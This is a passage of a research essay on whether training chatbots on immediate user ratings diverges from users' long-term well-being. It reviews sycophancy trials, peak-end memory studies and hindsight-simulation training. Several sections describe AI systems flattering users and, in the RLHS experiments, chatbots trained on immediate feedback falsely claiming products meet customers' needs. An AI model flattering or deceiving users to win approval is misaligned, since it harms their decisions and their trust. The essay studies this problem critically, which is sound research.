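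Some evidence suggests that sycophantic chatbots harm people's social lives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants in total, including a three-week study of a sample that matched the US population. In that study, users of a sycophantic chatbot became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported lower satisfaction with their real social interactions. When participants could choose between response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one, mainly because it made them feel understood and not because its advice was better.

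This finding is closer to a real conflict between what people choose and how their lives go. Still, satisfaction with social interactions is self-reported. A user might be less satisfied with friends because the chatbot has raised their expectations, without seeing those friends less often or losing any. Three weeks is too short to tell whether friendships would suffer.

Other research has found benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a semester-long randomised trial of an AI intervention for students at several institutions. Loneliness fell in both groups, but significantly more steeply in the treatment group. Students who received the intervention also became more resilient and did better on some measures of positive emotion. A programme meant to support mental health may work differently from a general chatbot, so these results don't directly contradict the others. But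 they show that weeks or months of contact with AI needn't leave people worse off.

In these studies, warm or agreeable chatbots tend to look better immediately than later, but later measures of broad well-being usually show no difference. If a chatbot cheers someone up for an afternoon and has no effect on the following month, immediate ratings overstate its benefit, but it isn't harmful.

### Skills that a rating can miss

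Users' ratings of a chatbot's reply mostly measure the quality of the reply, not what users can do without the chatbot. A correct and clear answer to a homework question deserves high marks for accuracy and clarity whether or not the student has learned anything. Measuring the effect on skill requires taking the chatbot away and testing how the person performs alone.

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which using AI made them more productive at first, while their expertise gradually eroded. It also cites studies in which AI use harmed students' learning, but notes that AI can support learning if it is carefully designed and students get suitable guidance. The results seem to depend on how people use the system, so an average over all users may not mean much.

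Losing a skill doesn't always make a person's life worse. Sharma and colleagues, for example, don't consider people disempowered if relying on satellite navigation has left them unable to navigate by the stars. They think losing a skill is disempowering when people need it to see the world accurately or to act on their own values. An oncologist who can no longer spot an error in an AI system's output is a clearer case of disempowerment, because she needs the expertise she has lost to supervise the system.

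Specialists can be satisfied with every answer during such a year and still lose skill. No single answer causes the loss, and each rating can be accurate for its own answer. Loss of skill is therefore a harder case than the repealed workplace policy, where a single bad answer led to a later correction.

### Does training on ratings widen the gap?

None of the findings above shows what happens when developers train a model on ratings. Such training could plausibly make matters worse, because if people rate flattery highly, a reward model will learn to do the same, and the chatbot will learn to flatter more. Cheng and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues both make versions of this argument, but their experiments compared chatbots that the researchers had altered to be more or less agreeable or warm, not chatbots trained on different kinds of feedback.

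In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering, and it blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback in training. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that companies should offer a mode optimised for long-term well-being. They cite OpenAI's withdrawals of flattering updates as a sign that the problem isn't a rare exception.

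A developer's admission that its training method was at fault deserves some weight, since the company knew what it had changed and had no obvious reason to invent this explanation. But the admission is a diagnosis made after the event, not a controlled comparison of two models that differ only in how much they learned from short-term feedback. Users also noticed this fault and complained about it, whereas harm that builds up slowly, such as the loss of a skill, might produce no complaints.

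Sharma and colleagues ran a more direct test, and the result was less alarming. They had an AI model write prompts that invited disempowering replies, for example by asking what to do or seeking confirmation of a doubtful belief, and selected 360 of them. For each prompt, they generated 32 replies with Claude Sonnet 4.5, then used a preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons) to pick the best reply from samples of increasing size. Choosing from 32 replies selects more strongly for whatever the preference model scores highly than choosing from two does.

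Disempowering replies became neither much more nor much less common as the samples grew, which suggests that the preference model did not strongly favour them. This counts against the simple view that any training on preferences pushes a chatbot towards taking over people's decisions. But it isn't very reassuring, because the preference model didn't correct the problem either, and sometimes ranked a disempowering reply above a better one.

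Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour replies that were helpful, honest and harmless, so its scores didn't directly reproduce users' thumbs-up ratings. A model trained only on users' approval might behave differently. Picking the best of 32 replies is also much weaker optimisation than full reinforcement learning, and the prompts weren't typical of real use.

Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot on live users' reactions, and the version trained with more weight on hearts scored lower on helpfulness. Optimising one immediate signal can therefore damage another quality, but the researchers measured helpfulness at the time rather than through its effects on users' lives. In another training experiment, which used simulated hindsight, ratings rose while utility fell.

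Trends across models fit the argument but can't establish it. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. Training on short-term preferences could explain this, but so could a deliberate decision to make chatbots friendlier. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. They can't tell whether this happened because the models changed, different people left feedback, or users became more comfortable discussing personal problems.

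Denton and colleagues also caution that the behaviour encouraged by short-term feedback isn't the only cause of the long-term risks they describe. An honest chatbot that never flattered could still weaken someone's writing if it wrote everything for them. So even where ratings and outcomes diverge, changing the training signal might not remove the harm.

The evidence that a gap exists is therefore stronger than the evidence that training on ratings widens it. Enough optimisation of raw user approval would probably widen the gap, because people so consistently reward agreement. It is still unclear how much this happens in the mixed training that companies now use.

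### How long do the effects last?

The longest follow-up in this research is one year, in the study of cancer specialists that Denton and colleagues describe, but that study concerned professional expertise rather than how people's lives were going. The longest randomised trial followed students for a semester and found benefits. The trials of general chatbots lasted four weeks at most. If the effects of the nurse's career advice take ten years to appear, four weeks is less than 1% of that time.

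These studies don't directly support the claim that chatbots trained on short-term feedback cause harm lasting for years, but they also don't refute it, because they ended long before such harm could appear.

The short-term trends point in different directions, so it is risky to extrapolate from them. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment grew over the month while enjoyment of the relationship-seeking versions declined. In their separate study, people who had only one conversation with a relationship-seeking version were no more interested in AI companionship a month later, so repetition seems to matter for this outcome. In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, the small difference in well-being after one conversation had disappeared within three weeks. The effects of repeated use might add up to a large effect over several years, or people might get used to chatbots and adjust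 how they use them.

Sharma and colleagues describe one way small effects could accumulate. Someone who acts on a distorted belief may end up in circumstances that reflect the belief rather than their own values, and they make their next decision from there. A person who ends a good relationship on a chatbot's advice doesn't get it back when the conversation's influence wears off. It is plausible that a temporary change of mind could have permanent consequences in this way, but the researchers didn't follow anyone for long enough to observe it.

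A longer version of these trials would capture more delayed value, because it could add up people's well-being over more months, but it wouldn't necessarily capture trajectory-level value. In the questionnaires, people mostly reported how they were feeling, how lonely they were or what they thought of the chatbot at the time. Someone who had spent the month on a hard but worthwhile change could give the same answers as someone who had just had a bad month. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask people how the month fitted into the rest of their lives, and would need some reason to trust the answer.

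## Can people judge a whole life reliably if they are shown one?

Researchers could show a judge someone's whole life to find out how a hard month fitted into it, but nobody has time to watch a whole life. A person who is awake 16 hours a day is awake for 5,840 hours a year. If judging takes about as long as watching, one year of the nurse's life would take a full-time judge almost three years. Christiano and colleagues needed 700 comparisons for their simulated robots, and 700 comparisons between pairs of years would take over 4,000 years of full-time work. Anyone who judges a long stretch of life therefore has to work from a summary.

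### What a summary leaves out

The judge can value only what the summary includes. Suppose it lists only how many hours the nurse spent at each level of welfare. On the simplest additive view, nothing else matters. The list is also easy to make, because researchers can prompt her at random times to report how she feels, a method called experience sampling. If her answers on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, then 400 of them will usually give her average for the year to within 0.2 points. Multiplying that average by the number of hours gives the total, so nobody has to judge the year as a whole.

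A graph of her welfare over time would also show whether her life was getting better or worse. But Velleman's two marriages have the same graph, so a rater who cares about the difference between them needs something more like a short biography. The biographer has to decide which events to mention and how they are connected. If the biography says that a miserable year of retraining led to work the nurse loves, the biographer has already made much of the judgement the rater was supposed to make.

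An AI system could write the summary. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise entire novels. The model summarised small sections, then summarised those summaries, until it had one summary of the whole book. Models trained on smaller parts of the task helped people give feedback on the larger parts, so the human judges could work quickly without having read the books. The summaries were sensible, but they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books.

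GPT-3 is long out of date, and current models can process a whole novel at once. But a human judge who hasn't read the book still can't tell from the summary alone what is missing.

Working upwards from small sections is also risky when an event's importance only becomes clear later. A detail in chapter 3 may seem trivial until chapter 30, so a model that summarises chapter 3 alone may leave it out, and summarising the summaries can't bring it back. Similarly, a summary of the nurse's twenties might omit a failed evening class that turned out to be the start of her second career. A second pass could look for such details once the outcome is known, but then the outcome would influence which parts of her past the judge sees.

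### How people remember pain

Even with an accurate summary of an experience, people may give little weight to how long it lasted. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman in which people judged someone else's unpleasant experience, such as exposure to loud drilling. They saw a list of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, supposedly given every five minutes. The worst rating and the last one, weighted equally, accounted for 94% of the variance in people's judgements. Adding the length of the experience accounted for only 3% more.

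People judged the series of discomfort ratings 2-5-8 to be much worse than 2-5-8-4, although the longer series is the same except for five more minutes of discomfort at the end. Their judgments fit the average of the worst and last ratings (8 versus 6) rather than the sum of all the ratings (15 versus 19). Psychologists call this pattern the peak-end rule and use the term "duration neglect" for the disregard of length.

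Kahneman and colleagues then tested whether people would choose more pain for themselves. Thirty-two male students held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept that hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant but usually less painful. The researchers told them there would be a third trial and asked which of the first two they wanted to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the longer one, as did 24 of 37 people in a replication.

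The preference for the longer trial depended on how much the pain eased at the end. Among the 21 students whose reported pain fell by at least 2 points on a scale from 0 to 14, 17 chose the longer trial. Of the other 11, 5 did. Just over half of all the students correctly remembered which trial had lasted longer, but this had little bearing on their choices.

Hospital patients showed a similar pattern. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) reports a study in which patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Their later ratings of the whole procedure had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of their worst and final pain ratings, but only 0.03 with the procedure's length, which ranged from 4 minutes to more than an hour.

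*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a randomised trial of 682 patients that tested whether a less painful ending would improve patients' memory of the procedure. For half the patients, doctors left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. These patients had less pain in the final minutes than the others (1.7 compared with 2.5 out of 10) and afterwards rated their total discomfort lower (4.4 compared with 4.9). Over about the next five years, 53% of them returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. This difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' medical history, the reason for the procedure and what the doctors had found.

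The trial supports the peak-end rule less strongly than these ratings suggest. The extended procedures also happened to be slightly less painful in their earlier stages, although that difference wasn't significant. Multiplying average pain by average length gives about 97 for the extended procedures and 99 for the ordinary ones, so neither group clearly suffered more in total. Patients' average pain also predicted their memories better (a correlation of 0.56) than either the worst moment (0.44) or the final minutes (0.33) did alone.

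### Rating whole lives

*End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, 2001) reports three studies in which people rated whole lives. People rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than one with additional years that were only mildly pleasant. The researchers named this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. People also rated a terrible life as more desirable if it continued for some moderately bad years instead of ending abruptly. The researchers named this effect after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Russian writer who survived Soviet labour camps.

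Both effects contradict the idea that people judge a life by adding up its good and bad years. But they don't by themselves show that people give endings special weight, because averaging the years would produce the same effects. The invented lives below, with one welfare rating for each stage, illustrate the difference.

| Life | Sum | Average | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 9, 9 | 27 | 9 | 9 |
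| 9, 9, 9, 6 | 33 | 8.25 | 7.5 |
| 9, 9, 6, 9 | 33 | 8.25 | 9 |

If people judge a life by adding up its stages, the extra stage makes the life better. If they average the stages, it makes the life worse by the same amount wherever it comes. If they follow the peak-end rule, it makes the life worse only when it comes last. Diener and colleagues also put the additional years in the middle of a life and found weaker effects than at the end. This suggests that endings carry extra weight, although averaging could still explain some of the effect.

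### Later evidence

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results on how people evaluate past experiences. The average of an experience's peak and end correlated at 0.58 with people's overall evaluations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). The length of an experience had essentially no effect. The plain average of all moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and end did, and whether the experience was getting better or worse was a weaker predictor than either.

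Duration neglect is better established than any special role for peaks and endings. The average of the peak and ending is hard to separate from the average of the whole experience, because an experience with a better peak and ending usually has a better overall average too. Alaybek and colleagues also cite a 2016 paper by Tully and Meyvis whose title denies that people inherently give endings too much weight.

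In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) analysed four experience-sampling datasets from everyday life, with 1,889 people and 131,575 measurements in total. Peaks and endings disproportionately influenced how people later judged their well-being over the period. This influence varied with whether the question was general or specific, and with whether the researchers defined a peak or an ending as a moment, a day or a week. Better wording of the question might therefore remove some of the bias.

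The choice of judges can also matter. Wirtz, Chiu and Diener found no difference between European Americans and Asian Americans in their average ratings during a week. When asked at the end to rate the whole week, European Americans rated it higher than the average of their own daily reports, but Asian Americans did not. A developer who trained only on the weekly ratings would conclude that the European Americans had had better weeks.

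Agreement between judges doesn't show that they are right. In the colonoscopy study that Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin describe, doctors' ratings of a patient's discomfort correlated with the patient's own at 0.67, and the doctors seemed to follow the same peak-end rule. If raters share a bias, hiring more of them makes the average rating more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

### A standard based on moments

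To call any of these judgements biased, we need a standard. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin propose one based on instant utility, which is how good or bad a person feels at a given moment, with zero as the neutral point. They ask how to rank whole experiences by their total utility and give three conditions:

- **Neutral time:** adding a neutral period doesn't change the total.
- **Better moments:** raising instant utility at any moment never lowers the total.
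- **Separability:** replacing one part of an experience with a better part makes the whole better, whatever comes before or after it.

They prove that, given some technical assumptions, these conditions hold exactly when total utility ranks experiences by

∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and gives neutral moments a value of 0. Separability is what allows each period to contribute its own amount regardless of the others. The condition on neutral time then ensures that a period contributes the same amount wherever it comes. An hour of pleasure followed by a neutral hour is worth as much as the hour of pleasure alone, and so is a neutral hour followed by an hour of pleasure.

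The total therefore depends only on how long the person spends at each level of instant utility. This is called time neutrality, and it also assumes that nobody discounts moments for being in the past or the future. A fourth condition makes v a straight line, so the total is the area under the curve of instant utility over time. It requires that the ranking of two experiences stays the same if instant utility rises by the same amount for the same length of time in both.

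Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin defend separability even though your enjoyment of a strenuous walk this afternoon depends on whether you spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. They argue that the morning's effect is already included in how the walk feels. Their reply resembles the attempts by Dorsey and by Hersch and Weltman to put the story of a life inside its moments, but instant utility includes only what the person feels at the time. If the nurse's retraining turns out to be worthwhile ten years later, that can't change how the year felt.

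Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin apply this standard only where a separate value judgement has already made pleasure and pain the relevant criterion. They say this doesn't include all human outcomes, and they don't claim that the standard settles how good a life is. The standard also requires feelings to be measured on the same scale throughout, and they expect this to fail for comparisons as distant as a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult.

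### Are people making a mistake?

It is hard to see the choice to repeat the longer trial in the cold-water experiment as anything but a mistake. Most participants said that the longer trial had caused less overall discomfort, although it included all the pain of the shorter one plus more. None of them mentioned in their comments an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have preferred to keep a hand in the slowly warming water. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) think the rule that more moments of misery make an experience worse has the force of a logical principle.

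People also seem to correct the mistake when it is easy to see. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin report that people almost always avoid the extra pain when they choose between two hypothetical series of pain ratings, one longer than the other. When they see one such series at a time, most people judge it by the peak-end rule. This is good evidence that they are making an error by their own standards, and it favours collecting feedback through comparisons rather than separate ratings.

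The preference for a life that improves is harder to dismiss. Philosophers such as Velleman, Glasgow and Kamm hold it after careful thought, and many people might keep it after seeing an improving life and a declining life side by side with their equal totals. A side-by-side comparison exposes an error only when one option is clearly worse, such as when it contains everything in the other option plus some extra pain. It can't show that a preference between two lives is mistaken if they contain the same good and bad years in a different order.

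The ratings alone can't show which reading is right, because they never separate what a judge values from the mistakes the judge makes. We can write

rating = value + error

Suppose people rate a life that gets better over time 2 points above one that gets worse, though both contain the same total well-being. The 2-point gap is all error if a life's value is the sum of the value of its moments, but it is accurate if the improving life really is 2 points better. More ratings of the same kind can't settle which explanation is right, because both fit the ratings perfectly. Choosing between them requires a view about what makes a life good.

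Someone who thinks the shape of a life matters doesn't have to defend every rating people give to whole lives. Velleman thinks momentary welfare matters too, so he has no obvious reason to accept that length is irrelevant. The judgment behind the James Dean effect, that a life is better if it ends on a high point than if some mildly pleasant years follow, is doubtful for the same reason. Presumably few people with several such years ahead would want to lose them so that their life could end on a high point.

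The experiments also give little support to the narrative explanation of why shape matters. Volunteers in the cold-water study sat passively through the pain, and the films that Fredrickson and Kahneman showed had no plot. People who follow the peak-end rule would prefer the life that rises from 1 to 10 over the one that falls from 10 to 1 because it ends better, even if its early hardships led to nothing. They would rate nnannbnn and nnbnnann the same, since both contain the same failure and success and end with an ordinary year.

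### Training on these judgements

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on ratings that follow the peak-end rule. If the model scores each stage of a life separately and adds up the scores, it can even get the sign of a stage's value wrong. In the earlier example, the life 9, 9, 9 gets a rating of 9, and the life 9, 9, 9, 6 gets 7.5. To fit both ratings, the model has to score the last stage at −1.5, although it was pleasant. Similarly, the Solzhenitsyn effect would lead it to give a moderately bad stage a positive score. An agent trained on these scores would avoid mildly pleasant years and seek out moderately bad ones, which is wrong whether or not the shape of a life matters.

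This problem would be smaller if the developer compared only lives of the same length. Each stage would then take the place of another, so the model could learn that a mildly pleasant stage is worse than a wonderful one but better than a terrible one. The model still couldn't learn that the order of the stages matters.

A model that uses the whole history could still learn the peak-end rule. It would then score nine barely pleasant years followed by a superb one above ten very good years, because the first life peaks and ends at 10 and the second at 9. Human judges might well reject such an extreme case, but training could push an agent towards it if the judges had never seen one like it.

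If the effects of order on overall ratings are errors, the developer can correct them by replacing those ratings with the sum of ratings made at each moment. But a sum ignores order, so a life that gets better would score the same as one with the same ratings in reverse. This correction would remove some of the value the developer was trying to capture if the order of a life really matters.

Developers can fix some of the errors without taking a side on whether a rising life is better. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin suggest asking people to estimate the length of an experience and its average quality separately, so that a formula can give length its proper weight. Developers could also show lives side by side and let judges revise a rating once they see what it implies. If judges still preferred the rising life after these changes, developers could at least rule out that they had forgotten how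 long each part lasted.

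## Can simulated hindsight replace waiting for the outcome?

Even a perfect judge of lives can't rate the nurse's next ten years until she has lived them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to avoid the wait. In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a language model predicts what will happen after a user acts on a chatbot's advice, and a judge sees this prediction before rating the advice.

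### Why forecasts reward exaggeration

The theory behind the method concerns a user who talks to a chatbot and then acts. What matters is the user's utility afterwards:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the situation at time t, aₜ is what the user does, r is the reward according to the user's own preferences, and γ is the discount factor. Nobody knows U when the conversation ends, so a rating at that point depends on an expectation. Liang and colleagues define two such expectations:

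foresight value = expected U, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected U, given what a world model predicts

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture. Buying a set that has it is worth 1, and buying one that lacks it is worth −1. If the customer thinks a set has 8K with probability p, the foresight value of buying it, which is the value the customer expects beforehand, is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. A customer who is completely unsure (p = 0.5) expects 0. If the chatbot confidently says that the set has 8K, p might rise to 0.95 and the foresight value to 0.9, although the television is the same. Training on ratings given before the customer finds out therefore rewards the chatbot for making the customer optimistic, whether or not the optimism is justified.

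With hindsight feedback, the world model assigns its own probability q to the set having 8K, and buying scores 2q − 1. The developers leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so the chatbot's claims can't raise q and can only affect what the customer does. Suppose the set lacks 8K but the world model gives it a 30% chance of having it. Despite this error, buying scores −0.4 and leaving the shop scores 0, so the chatbot does better by telling the customer not to buy.

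This protects against exaggeration, but not against every error in the simulator. If q were 0.9, buying would score 0.8, and training would reward the chatbot for selling the wrong television, even if it had to lie to do so. The simulator's errors are harmless only if they don't change which choice looks best. The judge also still sees the conversation, so the chatbot could still earn some credit for being charming.

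### One purchase under both kinds of feedback

The training data come from simulated customers. For each comparison, the procedure is:

1. A language model playing the customer consults the chatbots of two shops and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. The world model simulates the result, such as whether the item has the feature the customer needs.
3. A language model acting as judge sees the conversations and the results, and picks the shop with the more satisfactory service.
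4. A standard algorithm trains the chatbot on these choices.

Ordinary training on immediate feedback leaves out step 2.

In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Option A has 8K and costs $1,860, option B costs $1,010 but its description doesn't specify the resolution, and option C has 8K and costs $1,438. Only the chatbot can see these details. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback says that B is the cheapest set with 8K, and the customer buys it. A chatbot trained on simulated hindsight recommends C.

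Suppose B turns out not to have 8K, and a judge compares the two conversations.

| | Customer buys B | Customer buys C |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer expects | 8K for $1,010 | 8K for $1,438 |
| What the customer gets | No 8K | 8K |
| True utility | −1 | 1 |

The first conversation looks better when judged immediately, because the customer seems to have saved $428. A judge who learns what happened would prefer the second conversation. Buying A would have a utility of 0.77, because the utility of a suitable purchase is the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid.

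### What the experiments found

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. They trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 comparisons for each kind of advice. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the customer, the judge and the world model. In most tests, the researchers gave the judge only the result of the customer's own choice, which they call partial hindsight.

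They used two training algorithms. PPO trains a reward model on the comparisons and then optimises the chatbot against it, while DPO adjusts the chatbot directly to fit the comparisons. The results for shopping with Llama-2-7B are below, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback, DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight, DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
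| Immediate feedback, PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight from a smaller simulator, PPO | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers who bought nothing would have had a utility of 0, so the chatbots trained on immediate feedback left customers worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing. A mean of −0.71 is possible only if at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. Hindsight training made the advice useful, but only slightly. A score of 1 wasn't always possible, because sometimes none of the three options met the customer's requirement.

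The last row supports the claim that the simulator need not be accurate. In that test, Llama-2-7B was both the chatbot being trained and the world model, and hindsight still brought utility above zero. However, the outcome was easy to simulate because it depended mainly on whether an item had one feature.

In the restaurant and course experiments with Llama-3-8B, training on immediate feedback again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight training improved utility. Some effects carried over to tasks outside the training data. On HaluEval, a test of whether models can recognise made-up claims, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on question answering was 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback about shopping, and 58% after hindsight training.

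These experiments compare the same model trained with different feedback, so they show that training on immediate ratings can widen the gap between ratings and outcomes. We can't infer from them how often this happens in commercial chatbots, because the models are small and old, and the simulated customers had no way to check a claim before buying.

### The study with people

Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online and gave each of them one of ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained on partial hindsight. Each participant needed an item that met a certain requirement. They asked the chatbot about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then found out whether their item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to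 keep or return the item.

| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The paper doesn't give standardised effect sizes, but we can calculate them from the means and standard deviations. The two chatbots differ by about 0.8 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect, on both the second rating and true utility. They differ by only 0.05 on the first rating, so people rated them almost equally before learning the outcome.

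The effects are large, but ten scenarios are a small sample of what a chatbot might say. The researchers generated the replies in advance, so the twenty people in a scenario didn't provide twenty independent tests of the models. The rate of false claims across the scenarios was 80% for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and zero for the other, which explains much of the result. Participants also weren't spending their own money, and half finished in under five minutes.

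### When the judge doesn't see the alternatives

One of the paper's examples shows hindsight training going wrong. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them and cost $950 and $770, while option C's description had no information about whether its racks were adjustable. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight recommended A as the only suitable one. The customer bought it, for a utility of 770/950 = 0.81.

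The racks do adjust, so this customer has no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues point out that partial hindsight leaves out the other items, so it may still encourage a chatbot to hide price information. Their remedy, oracle hindsight, gives the judge all the information.

For a career, the corresponding information is much harder to get. If the nurse retrains and enjoys programming, she may never learn that managing a clinic would have suited her better. A simulator would have to model the decade after her choice, model the same decade under several alternatives, and get the differences between them right.

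*OpenClaw-RL* (2026), a later method, gets hindsight from what really happens next rather than from a simulation. A model looks at a reply together with the user's next message, or with the output of a software tool that the chatbot used. If these show how the reply could have been better, the model writes a hint of one to three sentences. This avoids the problem of an inaccurate simulator, but the hindsight extends only one step. A customer who believes a false claim about a television will probably just say thank you. The method would also have missed the user who learned from a colleague that a workplace policy no longer existed, unless he had gone back and told the chatbot.

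### From a purchase to a decade

Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how far a simulation has to run. Suppose the judge sees N steps after the conversation. The steps left out can change the comparison between two conversations by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

This limit shrinks towards zero as N grows. With one step per day and γ = 0.9997, which gives an effective horizon of about ten years, a one-month simulation leaves 99% of the weight on days the judge doesn't see. A ten-year simulation still leaves about a third. The result concerns only the length of the simulation and assumes that the steps the judge sees are correct.

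Because U is defined as a sum of rewards for separate steps, simulated hindsight can account for delayed value, but it can account for trajectory-level value only if the state records the relevant past.

A developer could use the same procedure without this definition by showing the judge a whole simulated decade and asking for one rating. The judge would be working from a summary and might follow the peak-end rule. The simulator would also have to determine how events were connected. A language model can easily write a story in which a miserable year of retraining leads to work the nurse loves, but it might write this because stories often go that way, not because her life probably would. The judge would then be rewarding the chatbot for a good story.

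Keeping the simulator independent of the advice is also harder. In the shopping experiments, the world model needs only the customer's choice of item. To simulate the nurse's next ten years, it needs much more of what the chatbot told her, including how to prepare and what to expect, because this affects how she behaves. If the simulator is given the claim that "graduates of this course nearly always find jobs", it may treat this as true and simulate a successful job search. Training would then reward the chatbot for exaggerating again, this time because the exaggeration influences the simulator. Developers could try to give the simulator only the nurse's plan, without the claims that persuaded her, but the two are often hard to separate.

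### How accurately can language models simulate a person?

A simulator of the nurse's life would have to predict whether she would finish the course, what job she would find and how she would feel about it. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could make an easier prediction, how particular people would answer new survey questions. Each digital twin was a language model imitating a real person, given that person's answers to over 500 questions about personality, cognitive abilities, economic preferences and other subjects.

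The researchers ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to apply for a particular job, and compared the twins with several simpler alternatives. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the predicted and real answers, with the gap expressed as a fraction of the scale.

| Basis for the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.00 |
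| Language model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Language model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Language model with over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Random answers score 0.629, so an accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 above chance. The 500 answers did not significantly improve accuracy over the demographic facts. They did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. A simulator might therefore predict the nurse's prospects little better than it could from her age, education and income alone.

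The twins also had systematic faults, and Peng and colleagues list five distortions, including stereotyping and excessive rationality. If a simulated nurse were too rational, she might study more steadily than the real one and finish courses the real one would abandon. Training on her simulated future would then make retraining look too attractive. Newer models or better sources of information may reduce these problems. Peng and colleagues note that an earlier study, which based its twins on two-hour interviews, reported much more encouraging results, though it measured correlation differently and its data aren't public.

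### How predictable are lives?

Predictions of what will happen to people years later have a poor record. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used data on American children from birth to age 9 to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, covering education, money, health and relationships. They had over 15,000 variables to choose from and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome.

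Most outcomes were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable ones, the elaborate procedure usually did little better than a simple one. But this study used conventional machine learning on about 2,100 families, so we can't infer from it how well a modern language model with richer data would do.

Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) give more reason for optimism in *LifeSentence*. They trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey, including events such as job changes, marriages, births and diagnoses. Given a history cut off at a random point, the model correctly predicted the type of the next event 61.6% of the time, and both the type and the person's age at the event 35.3% of the time. The best conventional method scored 58.2% and 15.0%, so most of the improvement was in timing. All the models did worse for people in their twenties, when many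 careers begin.

Liu and colleagues also had the model generate the rest of each recorded history, which covered 23 years on average. Of the types of event that appeared in either the predicted or the real history, about 63% appeared in both. This is impressive for a forecast of two decades, but the events are coarse. The model could correctly predict that the nurse will change jobs at thirty-one without predicting whether she will be glad she did.

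These scores also measure how well the model predicts the lives people went on to lead, whereas advice depends on how someone's life would differ if they made another choice. Nurses who retrain may have more savings or confidence than those who don't, so a model could accurately predict what happens to people who retrain and still be wrong about what retraining would do for this nurse. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) similarly notes that simulated people can give plausible responses without reacting to interventions as real people do.

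Simulators built for testing chatbots don't yet come close to covering a decade. *LifeSim* (Duan, Huang and Wei, 2026) describes a "long-horizon" simulator of users' lives, and its benchmark gives each of 120 simulated users a sequence of ten events. The users' long-term preferences stay the same, which makes sense for testing whether an assistant can learn someone's tastes but leaves out the possibility that the nurse will want different things at forty.

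### Would a rough simulator be good enough?

A simulator could help train a chatbot to give better advice without exactly predicting anyone's life, as long as it got the average effects right. Random errors tend to cancel out over many users and simulated futures.

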